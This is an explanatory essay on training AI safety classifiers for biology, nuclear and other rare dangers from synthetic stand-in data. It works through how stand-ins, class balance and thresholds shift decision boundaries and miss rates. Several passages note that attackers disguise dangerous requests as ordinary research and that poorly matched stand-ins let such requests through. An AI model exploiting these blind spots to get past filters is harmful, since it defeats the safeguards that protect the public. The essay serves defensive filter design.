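# Synthetic substitutes for rare and dangerous data and their effect on decision boundaries

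## Why real examples are missing and what a classifier learns from substitutes

A safety classifier is a program that sorts inputs into those to flag and those to let through. It learns from labelled examples of both kinds. For some dangers, hardly any examples exist or collecting them is not allowed, so developers make substitutes, called synthetic data.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, presumably receives very few genuine requests for help with a biological weapon, and the people who make them have every reason to disguise them. Smaller AI systems screen the requests that reach its model Claude Fable 5, and when one of them detects a risky biology task, a less capable model answers instead. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company retrained this filter in August 2026. Staff rewrote its "constitution", the rules about which content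 to block and which to allow, and asked experts for comments. They then developed new training data from the rules. The filter therefore learned to separate dangerous from harmless biology at least partly from examples based on a written description of the danger.

A stand-in is a synthetic example used in place of real data that can't be obtained, and a generator is whatever produces it. Whether a classifier trained on stand-ins learns the same decision boundary as one trained on real data depends largely on why the real data are missing and how the developer replaced them.

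### Why the data are missing

The most obvious reason real examples are missing is that the base rate, the share of real inputs that are dangerous, is low. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT, or one in 2,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, reviewers would have to read about twenty million messages to find ten thousand such examples. For developers with too few samples to train a good classifier for each risk, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that classifies content by reading a written policy. But OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still perform better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

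Specialists could write the missing examples, but those examples may themselves be dangerous. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents refuse the right biology tasks. Its 61 legitimate tasks come from published research, while its 46 dangerous ones are fictional, with the hazard hidden in attached data such as a protein sequence. Two examples are public, and access to the full set is restricted. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test of 542 prompts, all written by hand by 15 specialists. Some are harmless questions close to a dangerous topic, because a filter also needs good examples of what to allow. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, only AI developers and verified researchers can get the prompts, and they have to apply, so even where good examples exist,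 most people who build filters do not have them.

Real examples are sometimes missing because the law limits collecting and using them. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) lists these limits among the obstacles that synthetic data may overcome. Sexual images of children are the clearest case, because possessing them is a crime in most countries, with narrow exceptions at best. A company that wants to train a detector therefore cannot simply collect them. In many places, producing realistic synthetic versions is also a crime, so they cannot serve as a substitute there.

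Privacy and secrecy can keep data from the people who need it. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear arsenal, built a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the agency had to keep some of its information classified and the company had to protect its users' data, so they used synthetic prompts, which Anthropic generated from examples the agency supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts.

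Some threats do not exist yet, so no archive holds requests about them, as with a pathogen that nobody has designed. Anthropic's account of its biology filter cites a US intelligence assessment that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats". Road traffic presents a milder version of the problem, since a developer may want to test an image classifier on accidents that no camera has recorded. *Beyond Privacy* (van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2023) mentions computer-generated pictures of accidents, made more lifelike by image processing, as one way to simulate them.

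### Three ways of making a stand-in

The simplest generator changes a real example in a way that should not affect its label. A rotated photograph of a bicycle still shows a bicycle. It is harder to tell which changes to rows of numbers preserve the label, so a common method called SMOTE interpolates instead. It picks two similar examples of the rare class and places a new one at a random point on the line between them. For text, a language model can make the changes. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) used uncensored models to rewrite 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan. An automatic moderation tool still rated 184 of the rewrites as harmful. The other 16 had apparently crossed the boundary between harmful and harmless, which such examples are supposed to help a classifier learn.

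Another way is to fit a statistical model to the real examples and sample from it. Van Breugel and van der Schaar define synthetic data of this kind as the output of a random mathematical model fitted to real data to mimic all or part of its distribution. The model may be as simple as a bell curve with the right centre and width, or it may be a deep network that produces faces or patient records. A developer can generate as many new examples as needed, including examples of a population unlike the original, such as an older one. But all the model's information about the dangerous class comes from the real dangerous examples, so if there were only thirty of those, ten thousand samples would add no information about the class. The samples are not automatically private either, because a fitted model can memorise records and reproduce them.

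The third way is to prompt a language model with a description of the danger, which requires no real dangerous examples. Developers used this approach at large scale for HaloGuard, a family of openly released filters. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) starts from 46 written policies with 2,940 subcategories. It adapts this design from the method Sharma, Tong and colleagues used at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). For each harmful subcategory, the pipeline also generates benign counterparts that keep the topic and alarming vocabulary and change only the intent. The resulting dataset has about 1.26 million records. In 2023, van Breugel and van der Schaar still questioned whether prompted models counted as data generators, because people mostly asked them for one or a few samples at a time.

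Data generated by prompting depends heavily on the description in the prompt. A form of misuse that the description's writers did not think of will appear in the data only by luck. Prompts written by human specialists, such as those in BioTIER, have the same limitation, although specialists can draw on experience that isn't in any written policy.

### Training on stand-ins and testing on them

Substitutes used for training help determine the classifier's decision boundary, while those used for testing determine what the developer believes about that boundary without moving it.

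Accounts differ on whether the nuclear classifier was trained on synthetic prompts or only tested on them. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used them to "train and test" it. Anthropic says its staff turned the agency's list of risk indicators into a classifier and then generated prompts to check it. But they also refined the classifier after each round of checking, so the test prompts helped shape it, somewhat as training data would.

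Poor synthetic training data puts the decision boundary in the wrong place, which a test on real inputs could reveal. Poor synthetic test data can hide a misplaced boundary or make a good one look bad. If the same generator supplies both sets, any kind of request it never produces is missing from both, so the test can't reveal that gap in the training data.

### Scores, errors and the best possible line

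The real distribution describes how often each possible input occurs in actual use, and the synthetic distribution describes how often a generator produces it. The inputs that a classifier should flag form the dangerous class, and the rest form the benign class. Some inputs are ambiguous because the same question may come from a student on one day and a poisoner on another, so each of these belongs to the dangerous class with some probability.

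Most classifiers score each input, and the system flags those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Raising the threshold increases the miss rate (the share of dangerous inputs let through), while lowering it increases the false-alarm rate (the share of benign inputs flagged). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent* describes a fast filter that picks out biology-related content for closer inspection. OpenAI set the filter's threshold to catch at least 95% of such content, and accepted that its safeguards as a whole would sometimes block safe uses.

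The evidence that an input carries is its likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the input is in the dangerous class than in the benign class. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a certain phrase appears in half of the dangerous requests and one in a thousand of the benign ones. The phrase's likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.001, or 500. A million requests would include 100 dangerous ones, 50 of them with the phrase, and 999,900 benign ones, about 1,000 of them with the phrase. About 20 of every 21 requests flagged for the phrase would therefore be benign, even though the filter's false-alarm rate is only 0.1%. OpenAI makes the same point about medicine, noting that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

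Flagging the phrase anyway causes about 1,000 false alarms and prevents 50 misses, so the filter should flag it if a miss is more than twenty times as bad as a false alarm. Most people would put the ratio far higher than twenty when a miss means helping with a pathogen and a false alarm means refusing a homework question.

Getting this calculation right for every possible input gives the Bayes-optimal boundary, the dividing line with the lowest possible expected loss on the real distribution. It runs where the likelihood ratio equals a value set by the base rate and how bad each kind of error is. *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) treats the case in which both kinds of error are equally bad, so the best classifier picks the more probable label for each input. The two errors are rarely equally bad for safety filters. Anthropic's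 biology filter deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign, and the boundary should fall roughly there if missing a harmful request could be catastrophic.

### What "distribution-matched" can mean

A classifier trained on substitutes approximates the best decision boundary for the synthetic distribution. Developers may call their substitutes "distribution-matched" to reassure people, but the phrase has at least three meanings.

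Synthetic data may resemble the real data only in having the same mean and covariance, which describes how widely each feature varies and how the features vary together. This is called moment matching, and data that match in this way can still be distributed very differently. For example, a quantity that is always −1 or +1, equally often, has mean 0 and variance 1, as does a standard bell curve, even though the bell curve's values cluster around 0 and the first quantity is never near it. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, discuss a somewhat stronger check, common with sensitive data such as health records, in which the data holder compares every pair of columns in the synthetic table with the same pair in the real one. Agreement shows that the correlations have been preserved, but in general it doesn't show that the synthetic data is reliable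 for an analysis that depends on several columns at once, as most classifiers do.

"Distribution-matched" may also mean that the overall mix of inputs is the same, ignoring labels. This is nearly useless for rare dangers, although it sounds much stronger. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a generator could get every benign request right and every dangerous one wrong, and its overall mix would differ from the real one by at most 0.01%. Few statistical comparisons would detect that difference, but a classifier trained on the data would learn nothing true about dangerous requests.

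In the demanding sense, the stand-ins have the same distribution as the real data within each class. Synthetic dangerous requests look like real ones and their different kinds appear in the right proportions, and the same holds for benign requests. Only this sense guarantees that every input keeps its likelihood ratio. It does not fix the overall mix of dangerous and benign requests, since a developer can combine two faithful classes in any ratio.

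Covariate shift is one simple way in which the data a classifier is used on can differ from its training data. The inputs change in frequency, but the correct label for each input stays the same. Anthropic's nuclear classifier had a similar problem when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, and it wrongly flagged some conversations about the news. Questions about the news became more common during those events, but they were as benign as before.

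Under label shift, the classes change in frequency while the inputs within each class stay the same. A developer causes it by training a classifier on realistic examples, half of them dangerous, for a service where only one request in 10,000 is dangerous. Datasets often overrepresent dangerous requests like this. BioTIER has 398 prompts that a model should refuse when they come from the general public and 144 that it should answer. That ratio is reasonable for a test but surely very different from the ratio in real traffic.

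Synthetic data may fit neither covariate shift nor label shift. Odunlami and colleagues assume covariate shift, in which the same labelling rule applies to real and synthetic inputs. But Anthropic notes that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Suppose an ordinary-looking question comes from an attacker one time in fifty, and the generator writes only blatant attackers. That question is then always benign in the synthetic data. Its probability of being dangerous has dropped from 2% to zero, which violates covariate shift, and the dangerous class has lost its disguised members, which violates label shift.

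## How substituting one class moves the decision boundary

Developers who lack dangerous examples usually have plenty of benign ones. Suppose the benign training data is real and only the dangerous data is synthetic. This substitution changes the classifier's score only by adding one term.

### The term that a substitute adds

Let p1(x) be the density of real dangerous inputs at x, meaning how common inputs like x are within the dangerous class, and let p0(x) be the same for real benign inputs. Let b be the base rate, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Among real inputs like x, dangerous ones occur in proportion to b·p1(x) and benign ones in proportion to (1 − b)·p0(x). Flagging x is therefore cheaper than letting it through whenever M·b·p1(x) is larger than F·(1 − b)·p0(x). Rearranging and taking logarithms gives the best rule, which flags x when

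log(p1(x)/p0(x)) > t, where t = log((1 − b)/b) + log(F/M).

The left side is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which depends on the input and which the classifier has to learn. The threshold t is the same for every input, and the developer can calculate it after training. Alsulaimawi (2026), in *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, uses this separation to train the networks once and then move only the threshold as the base rate changes.

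Now replace the real dangerous examples with stand-ins that have density q1(x). Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the classifier learns log(q1/p0) instead, and

log(q1/p0) = log(p1/p0) + log(q1/p1).

The added term log(q1/p1) is positive for the kinds of input the generator produces too often and negative for those it produces too rarely. The boundary stays the same exactly when adding this term never moves a score across t. If the term lowers a real score of t + 10 by 9, the filter still flags the input, but if it lowers a score of t + 0.1 by 0.2, the filter misses it. Substitutes can therefore be badly wrong about blatant requests without moving the boundary, but they have to be fairly accurate about ambiguous ones, which are probably also the hardest to write.

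If the addition were the same number c for every input, raising the threshold to t + c would undo it. The addition can't be constant everywhere if the two distributions differ, because each has to add up to 100%, so a generator that produces too much of one thing produces too little of another. But the addition only matters close to the boundary, and it may be nearly constant there.

A looser condition covers many more cases. Suppose that q1/p0 is an increasing function of p1/p0, so that whenever one input has a higher real likelihood ratio than another, it also has a higher synthetic one. Both scores then put all inputs in the same order. Any cut through the real ordering is also a cut through the synthetic ordering, only at a different number, so every threshold on the synthetic score is still optimal for some combination of base rate and costs. The developer just has to find the right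 one. (If the generator never produces some kind of dangerous input, the added term there is minus infinity, and no useful threshold brings those inputs back.)

### A worked example

Suppose the filter measures one feature x, which follows N(0,1) in benign inputs and N(3,1) in real dangerous ones, where N(m,1) is a bell curve with mean m and variance 1. Both classes are equally common and both errors equally bad, so the threshold t is 0. The real score is 3x − 4.5, which is zero at x = 1.5, halfway between the two means. Flagging everything above 1.5 gives a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of 6.7% each.

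Suppose next that the generator writes requests that are too blatant, with x following N(4,1). The classifier learns the score 4x − 8, which adds x − 3.5 to the real score and is zero at 2.0. An input at 1.8 has a real score of 0.9, but the added −1.7 makes it negative, so the filter lets it through when it should flag it. The same happens to everything between 1.5 and 2.0, and the real miss rate rises to 15.9%. A developer who tests on more stand-ins from the same generator would underestimate this rate, because the test gives only 2.3%.

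| Dangerous examples in training | Filter flags above | Real miss rate | Real false-alarm rate | Miss rate on the same kind of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, N(3,1) | 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Too blatant, N(4,1) | 2.0 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Too subtle, N(2,1) | 1.0 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Stand-ins that are too subtle cause the opposite error. The filter flags too many benign inputs, and the synthetic test overstates the filter's miss rate.

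In both cases the ranking is unchanged, because every score rises with x. For the blatant stand-ins, the learned score equals 4/3 times the real score, minus 2, so the correct boundary lies at a learned score of −2. Lowering the threshold from 0 to −2 returns the boundary to 1.5 and both error rates to 6.7%.

But to calculate that −2, the developer would have to know the real dangerous distribution. The developer can instead choose a tolerable false-alarm rate, say 6.7%, and find the threshold at which the filter flags that share of real benign inputs. That threshold is x = 1.5, however blatant the stand-ins were. As long as the ranking is intact, the Neyman–Pearson lemma guarantees that no other rule with the same false-alarm rate has a lower miss rate. But the developer still doesn't know the miss rate, and so can't tell whether 6.7% was a sensible rate to accept.

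Blatant examples are a problem even when they are real. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, study classifiers that learn from labelled positive examples and unlabelled ones, and note that people may have labelled certain examples because they were "more obviously positive". Kato, Teshima and Honda (2019), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias*, give an algorithm for this setting whose score ranks examples correctly, so it needs only a suitable threshold. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) states their assumption that one example is at least as likely as another to be positive if and only if it is at least as likely to be labelled. Applied to stand-ins, this assumption implies that q1/p0 increases with p1/p0, but is somewhat stronger than that condition. Checking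 either one requires a representative sample of dangerous inputs, which isn't available.

The order can easily change once inputs differ in more than one way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1% of benign requests contain crude threats and another 1% contain advanced technical questions. Among real dangerous requests the shares are 5% and 20%, which gives likelihood ratios of 5 and 20. A generator that overproduces threats might put them in 50% of its requests and technical questions in 8%, which gives ratios of 50 and 8. If the base rate and costs call for flagging ratios above 10, the best filter flags the technical questions and lets the threats through. A filter trained on the generator's requests does the reverse. Changing its threshold can't fix this, because any threshold low enough to flag the technical questions also flags the threats.

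### What ranking metrics can and can't detect

Developers often summarise a classifier by its AUROC, the probability that a random dangerous input scores higher than a random benign one. In *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?*, Ma, Lyu and Zhang (2026) prove that ordering inputs by their likelihood ratio maximises AUROC, the area under the precision–recall curve, and the balanced accuracy and F1 score at the best threshold. (F1 combines the share of dangerous inputs that a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct.) The result assumes continuous scores, so that ties don't matter. Any increasing function of the likelihood ratio does equally well, since only the order counts.

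In the worked example, the classifiers trained on N(3,1) and on N(4,1) both have an AUROC of 98.3% on real data. On a synthetic test set, the AUROC would be 99.8%. The equal real scores correctly show that the stand-ins did not harm the ranking, but they don't show that one filter misses more than twice as many dangerous inputs as the other. A high AUROC on real data is therefore good evidence that a suitable threshold exists, but it is not evidence that the developer is using it.

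### Balanced training sets and rare dangers

Even substitutes that perfectly match real data move the boundary if there are too many of them. A developer who generates one dangerous request for every benign one trains the classifier at a base rate of 50%, which puts the boundary at 1.5 in the example. If one real request in 1,000 is dangerous and both errors are equally bad, t is log(999), or about 6.9, and the boundary should be at 3.80.

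In a million requests, the filter that stays at 1.5 produces about 66,700 false alarms and 67 misses. The filter at 3.80 produces about 72 false alarms and 789 misses, so it lets through 79% of the dangerous requests. The 3.80 boundary is correct if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, but that is a strange assumption for a safety filter. If a miss is 999 times as bad, the term for that difference cancels the base-rate term and the boundary goes back to 1.5. Training on balanced data and leaving the threshold alone therefore amounts to assuming that ratio. That may be reasonable for a bioweapons filter, but the developer should choose the ratio deliberately rather than let the size of the dataset determine it.

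Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general correction. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of danger divided by the probability of harmlessness. The corrected odds are the classifier's odds multiplied by the odds of danger at the real base rate and divided by the odds of danger in the training set. The filter should flag an input if its corrected probability exceeds F/(F + M). For example, if a classifier trained on balanced data gives a request a 99% probability of being dangerous, its odds are 99 to 1. At a real base rate of 1 in 1,000, the correction divides those odds by 999, which lowers the probability to about 9%. If a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/21, or 4.8%, so the filter should still flag the request although it is probably benign. Elkan describes a similar case in which a bank refuses a large credit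 card payment that is most likely legitimate.

Developers can also adjust the training mix to reflect how serious each kind of error is, and Elkan proves a formula for how many benign examples to add or remove. But he recommends against this for the two standard kinds of classifier he examines, because the mix has little effect on what they learn. He advises training on the data as they are and correcting the probabilities afterwards.

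*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) directly tests that advice by predicting which of 3,369 women with ovarian tumours had cancer; about one in five did. With the usual cutoff of 50%, a model trained on the original data found 31% of the cancers and correctly classified 96% of the benign tumours. Balancing the training data by discarding benign cases, duplicating cancers, or interpolating new cancers with SMOTE raised the share of cancers found to around 70%, but also produced more false alarms. Lowering the original model's cutoff to 19% had a similar effect. The AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 throughout, and the balanced models greatly overestimated patients' risk. These were simple logistic regressions with three predictors, so the result may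 not carry over to every model. Ma and colleagues show that changing the balance can improve the ranking when the model is too restricted to represent the right order.

### What the correction assumes

Elkan's formula assumes pure label shift. Alsulaimawi shows that whether this assumption holds depends on the resampling method. Discarding benign examples at random preserves the likelihood ratio on average. SMOTE distorts the dangerous class, and the distortion disappears only as the number of real dangerous examples grows without limit. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020) say in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* that label shift "clearly fails" between synthetic and real images, because no image belongs to both distributions.

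When the assumption fails, the base-rate correction and the added term interact in ways that are hard to predict. With the blatant stand-ins from N(4,1) and a correction for a base rate of one in 1,000, the boundary lands at 3.73, slightly below the right value of 3.80, even though the same stand-ins put it too high at equal base rates. The error reverses because the added term, x − 3.5, changes sign at 3.5. Above that point, the generator produces too many examples, which inflates the score. So a developer can't assume that blatant stand-ins make a filter too lenient and that lowering the threshold will compensate.

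The correction also needs the real base rate, which may be unknown. Under label shift, the developer can estimate it from the share of traffic that the filter flags. That share equals the base rate times the share of dangerous inputs caught, plus the share of benign inputs times the false-alarm rate. Tachet des Combes and colleagues use a version of this method that works for any number of classes and needs no labels from the new data. But with the blatant stand-ins and a boundary at 2.0, the developer would use a miss rate of 2.3% when the true rate is 15.9%, and the estimated base rate would be 14% too low. The base rate of rare dangers is even harder to estimate, because at one dangerous request in 1,000, an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate by about as much as the base rate itself.

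Moving the threshold is harder on real filters than on bell curves, partly because the correct threshold may lie where the scores are least reliable. In the example, a classifier trained on balanced data should output 99.9% at the boundary of 3.80. If it outputs 99.95% instead, the likelihood ratio doubles. Alsulaimawi derives the general result that a small error in the probability distorts the ratio most near 0% and 100%. Some filters produce almost no scores between these extremes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a filter that reasons in text before giving its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. With false alarms limited to 1%, it kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

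Where the scores vary, a better threshold can improve a filter's performance a lot. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety test in Southeast Asian languages, compared thresholds for ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard 3, two openly available filters. Their F1 scores peaked at a threshold of around 0.1, well below the usual 0.5.

But a threshold can be wrong if the examples used to set it are unrepresentative. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, trained a Polish content filter on 26,248 texts, 1,294 of them synthetic. On a separate set of adversarial prompts, it still ranked inputs well but gave harmful ones far too low a probability. Rescaling the scores for each category fixed this. But 97% of those prompts were about crime, and thresholds fitted to them made the filter flag every safe text as crime. The worked example shows a milder form of the same effect. At a base rate of 97%,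 the best boundary is 0.34, which would flag 37% of benign inputs. Górski and colleagues refitted the thresholds on a balanced set that included safe texts. This made the filter usable, but it caught a smaller share of the adversarial prompts.

### Very different data, same classifier

Some synthetic data leads to the best classifier even though its inputs are distributed very differently from the real ones. *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation* (Xu, Sun and Cheng, 2023) gives several examples, counting missed dangers and false alarms as equally bad. In one, inputs lie on a line from −1 to 1, and in both the real and synthetic data, an input is dangerous 80% of the time on the right half and 20% of the time on the left. But 90% of the real inputs might fall on the right half, compared with only 10% of the synthetic ones. A classifier that only has to choose which half to flag picks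 the right half whichever data it is trained on. It is wrong on 20% of real inputs, and no classifier could do better.

In another construction, two thirds of the inputs are dangerous and one third are benign, and the generator instead mislabels a share of each. The best available classifier is the same for real and synthetic data, but this is a weak result because the only classifiers allowed are one that flags everything and one that flags nothing. Flagging everything is the better choice in both cases, even though it is wrong about every benign input.

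The general result is that training on synthetic stand-ins does not reduce accuracy if two conditions hold. The model must be able to represent the best possible rule, and for every input, the synthetic and real labels must either both be more likely dangerous or both be more likely benign. The mix of synthetic inputs then doesn't matter, provided it covers the real ones. According to *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), training leaves the classifier unconstrained on real inputs that the generator doesn't cover. If both kinds of error are weighted equally, the condition on labels is equivalent to requiring that log(q1/p1), together with any change in base rate, never moves a score across the threshold.

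Xu and colleagues' condition requires the real and synthetic probabilities to fall on the same side of 50%, but a safety filter may need a much lower threshold. In the earlier example, an ordinary-looking question has a 2% probability of being dangerous in reality and zero in the synthetic data, so it meets the condition. But if a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should flag anything above about 1%, and a filter trained on the synthetic data will let this question through. For safety filters, the condition therefore has to hold at the threshold the developer will use.

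The condition on the model matters too, as Xu and colleagues show with an example in which every synthetic label is correct. Inputs again lie between −1 and 1, and those on the right are dangerous, but the classifier sees only an input's distance from zero and flags everything beyond some cutoff as dangerous. Suppose 80% of real inputs are on the right and 80% of synthetic ones are on the left. If the cutoff can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2, training on real data sets it to 0, and the model is wrong on 20% of real inputs. Training on synthetic data sets it to 1/2, and the model is wrong on about half of them. If the cutoff must be between 1/4 and 1/3, the error rate on real inputs is higher after training on real data, at 35%, but lower after training on synthetic data, at 40%. A developer who trained both models on synthetic data would therefore get better results on real inputs from the less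 flexible one, and might wrongly conclude that it was the better design. Xu and colleagues prove that such reversals can't happen if the difference in performance between the two designs is large enough relative to the errors in the synthetic labels and the mismatch between real and synthetic inputs.

They also ran simulations with four common generators, training a linear classifier and a decision tree on the output of each. The generator whose samples were closest to the real distribution produced the most useful training data, and giving the generators more real examples generally improved both closeness and usefulness. A close match may be unnecessary in principle, but a developer who can't check which class the labels favor near the boundary has good reason to want one.

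## Matching means and covariances

A developer who can't get real dangerous examples may still get a summary of them. An agency with secret records, for example, might release the average of each feature and the covariances between features. The developer can then draw stand-ins from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, or its counterpart in several dimensions) with the same mean and covariance. Developers who have lost access to their original training data sometimes make Gaussian surrogates in much the same way. This moment matching puts the decision boundary in exactly the right place for some kinds of data, but for others the resulting filter is no better than random guessing.

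### Two Gaussian classes

Suppose that both real classes are Gaussian, with mean μ0 for benign inputs, mean μ1 for dangerous ones, and the same covariance matrix Σ. Define the squared distance of an input x from a mean μ as

d²(x, μ) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

This measures distance in units of the data's own spread, so a gap counts for less in a direction in which inputs vary a lot. The Gaussian density at x is a constant times exp(−d²/2), and the constant is the same for both classes because it depends only on Σ. The log-likelihood ratio is therefore half of d²(x, μ0) minus half of d²(x, μ1). The term xᵀΣ⁻¹x appears in both distances and cancels, which leaves

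log(p1(x)/p0(x)) = (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ1 − μ0), where m = (μ0 + μ1)/2.

This score is a weighted sum of the features, so the boundary is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more. Changing the threshold shifts the boundary without turning it. With means 0 and 3 and variance 1, the formula gives 3(x − 1.5), which equals the 3x − 4.5 from the earlier example. Cai and Liu (2011), in *A Direct Estimation Approach to Sparse Linear Discriminant Analysis*, call this Fisher's linear discriminant rule and note that it is optimal when the two classes are equally common.

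If the classes have different covariances, the xᵀΣ⁻¹x terms no longer cancel and the boundary is curved. For example, if benign inputs follow N(0,1) and dangerous ones follow N(3,4), the dangerous class has twice the standard deviation. With equal base rates and costs, the best filter then flags everything above 1.42 and everything below −3.42. Inputs below −3.42 are closer to the benign mean, but the dangerous class is spread widely enough to be their more likely source. Gaussian stand-ins also reproduce this rule, as long as the classifier can represent it. A Gaussian is fully determined by its mean and covariance, so if the real classes are Gaussian, stand-ins that match both have the same distribution.

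### Beyond the Gaussian

Real features are rarely Gaussian, but the linear rule also holds for a larger family, the elliptical distributions. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (Feng, 2026) constructs them by picking a direction at random, multiplying it by a random length, then stretching and shifting the result. The Gaussian is one member, and others have much heavier tails. When such a distribution has a density, the density is a constant times f(d²), where d is the distance from the centre and f is some function.

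Suppose the two classes share both Σ and f, and f decreases with distance. Then an input has a higher density in whichever class has the nearer mean. The Gaussian score is half the difference between the squared distances to the two means, so its sign also depends only on which mean is nearer. Gaussian stand-ins therefore give exactly the right boundary for the whole family when base rates are equal and both kinds of error are equally serious. Cai and Liu credit this result to Fang and Anderson (1990). The result requires a shared f, because if dangerous inputs have heavier tails than benign ones, an input far from both means may be more likely to be dangerous even when the benign mean is nearer.

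It also needs a covariance to match. Feng points out that when the covariance exists, it is a multiple of the stretching matrix, and the multiple doesn't change which mean is nearer. But some elliptical distributions have tails so heavy that no covariance exists. A developer could still calculate one from a sample, but the estimate would not converge as the sample grew.

Synthetic data that matches the real means and covariances can give the right boundary but the wrong error rate. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak and tails that fall off more slowly than a Gaussian's. For Laplace classes centred at 0 and 3 with standard deviation 1, the best boundary at equal base rates is 1.5, the same as for Gaussian classes. A filter with that boundary has an error rate of 6.0% on the real data, but testing it on Gaussian substitutes would give 6.7%.

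### Rare dangers

That result holds at a threshold of t = 0. When dangerous inputs are rare, t is usually well above zero, and the filter has to compare the difference in log f(d²) between the two classes with t instead of just finding the nearer mean. That difference depends only on the gap between the squared distances if log f is a straight line, which is true only of the Gaussian. For other elliptical classes, the linear rule is therefore generally exact only when the classes are equally common, or when the weights given to the two kinds of error happen to cancel the base rate.

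For the Laplace classes, the log-likelihood ratio is √2(|x| − |x − 3|), which rises until x = 3 and then stays at 3√2, or about 4.24. No input is therefore more than about 70 times as common among dangerous inputs as among benign ones. If one input in 1,000 is dangerous, even the most suspicious input has only a 6.5% chance of being dangerous. If both errors are also equally bad, the threshold t is 6.9, so the best rule flags nothing.

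Now replace both classes with Gaussians that have the same means and variances. Their log-likelihood ratio rises without limit, so the usual base-rate correction puts the boundary at 3.80. In a million inputs, this leads to the following errors:

| Rule and data | False alarms | Misses | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing, real Laplace inputs | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flag above 3.80, as tested on Gaussian stand-ins | 72 | 789 | 861 |
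| Flag above 3.80, real Laplace inputs | 2,309 | 839 | 3,148 |

The filter makes three times as many errors as no filter, although the developer would expect it to make slightly fewer. Most of the extra errors come from the benign class, whose real tail beyond 3.80 is about 32 times as heavy as the Gaussian one.

A developer who kept the real benign data and replaced only the dangerous class would avoid this mistake. The learned log-likelihood ratio would then peak at 4.67, below 6.9, so the filter would correctly flag nothing. But it would make a different mistake if a miss were twenty times as bad as a false alarm. In that case, t falls to 3.9 and the best rule flags everything above 2.88, while the filter trained on Gaussian dangerous examples flags only inputs between 3.18 and 5.65. It lets the most extreme inputs through because a few benign inputs are that extreme and almost none of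 the Gaussian examples are. It catches 37% of dangerous inputs, compared with 58% for the best rule.

### When matching destroys the signal

Moment matching can also fail when the classes are equally common. Suppose benign inputs follow N(0, 9.01), while half of dangerous inputs follow N(3, 0.01) and half follow N(−3, 0.01). Message length might behave a little like this if one group of attackers pasted in long templates of a standard size, another sent short commands, and ordinary users wrote messages of every length.

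The dangerous inputs have mean 0 and variance 9.01, of which 9 comes from the distance between each kind's center and the overall mean, and 0.01 from the spread within each kind. The Gaussian stand-in with the same mean and variance is therefore N(0, 9.01), which is also the distribution of the benign class. A classifier trained to separate the stand-in from the benign class performs at chance, however flexible it is and however many samples it gets.

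Yet the real classes are easy to tell apart. The best rule flags any input within about 0.25 of 3 or −3. It catches 99% of dangerous inputs and flags about 8% of benign ones, for an average error of about 5%. The mean and covariance were exactly right but contained none of the information needed to separate the classes.

### What the moments guarantee

Moments can also make a problem look easier than it is. In *Bounds on the Bayes Error Given Moments*, Frigyik and Gupta (2011) study how large the Bayes error (the error rate of the best possible rule) can be when only some moments of each class are known. For two equally common classes, it can be as high as 50% if only the means are known, which is no better than guessing. If the variances are also known and both equal σ², the worst-case error is between 2σ²/(4σ² + D²) and twice that, where D is the distance between the means.

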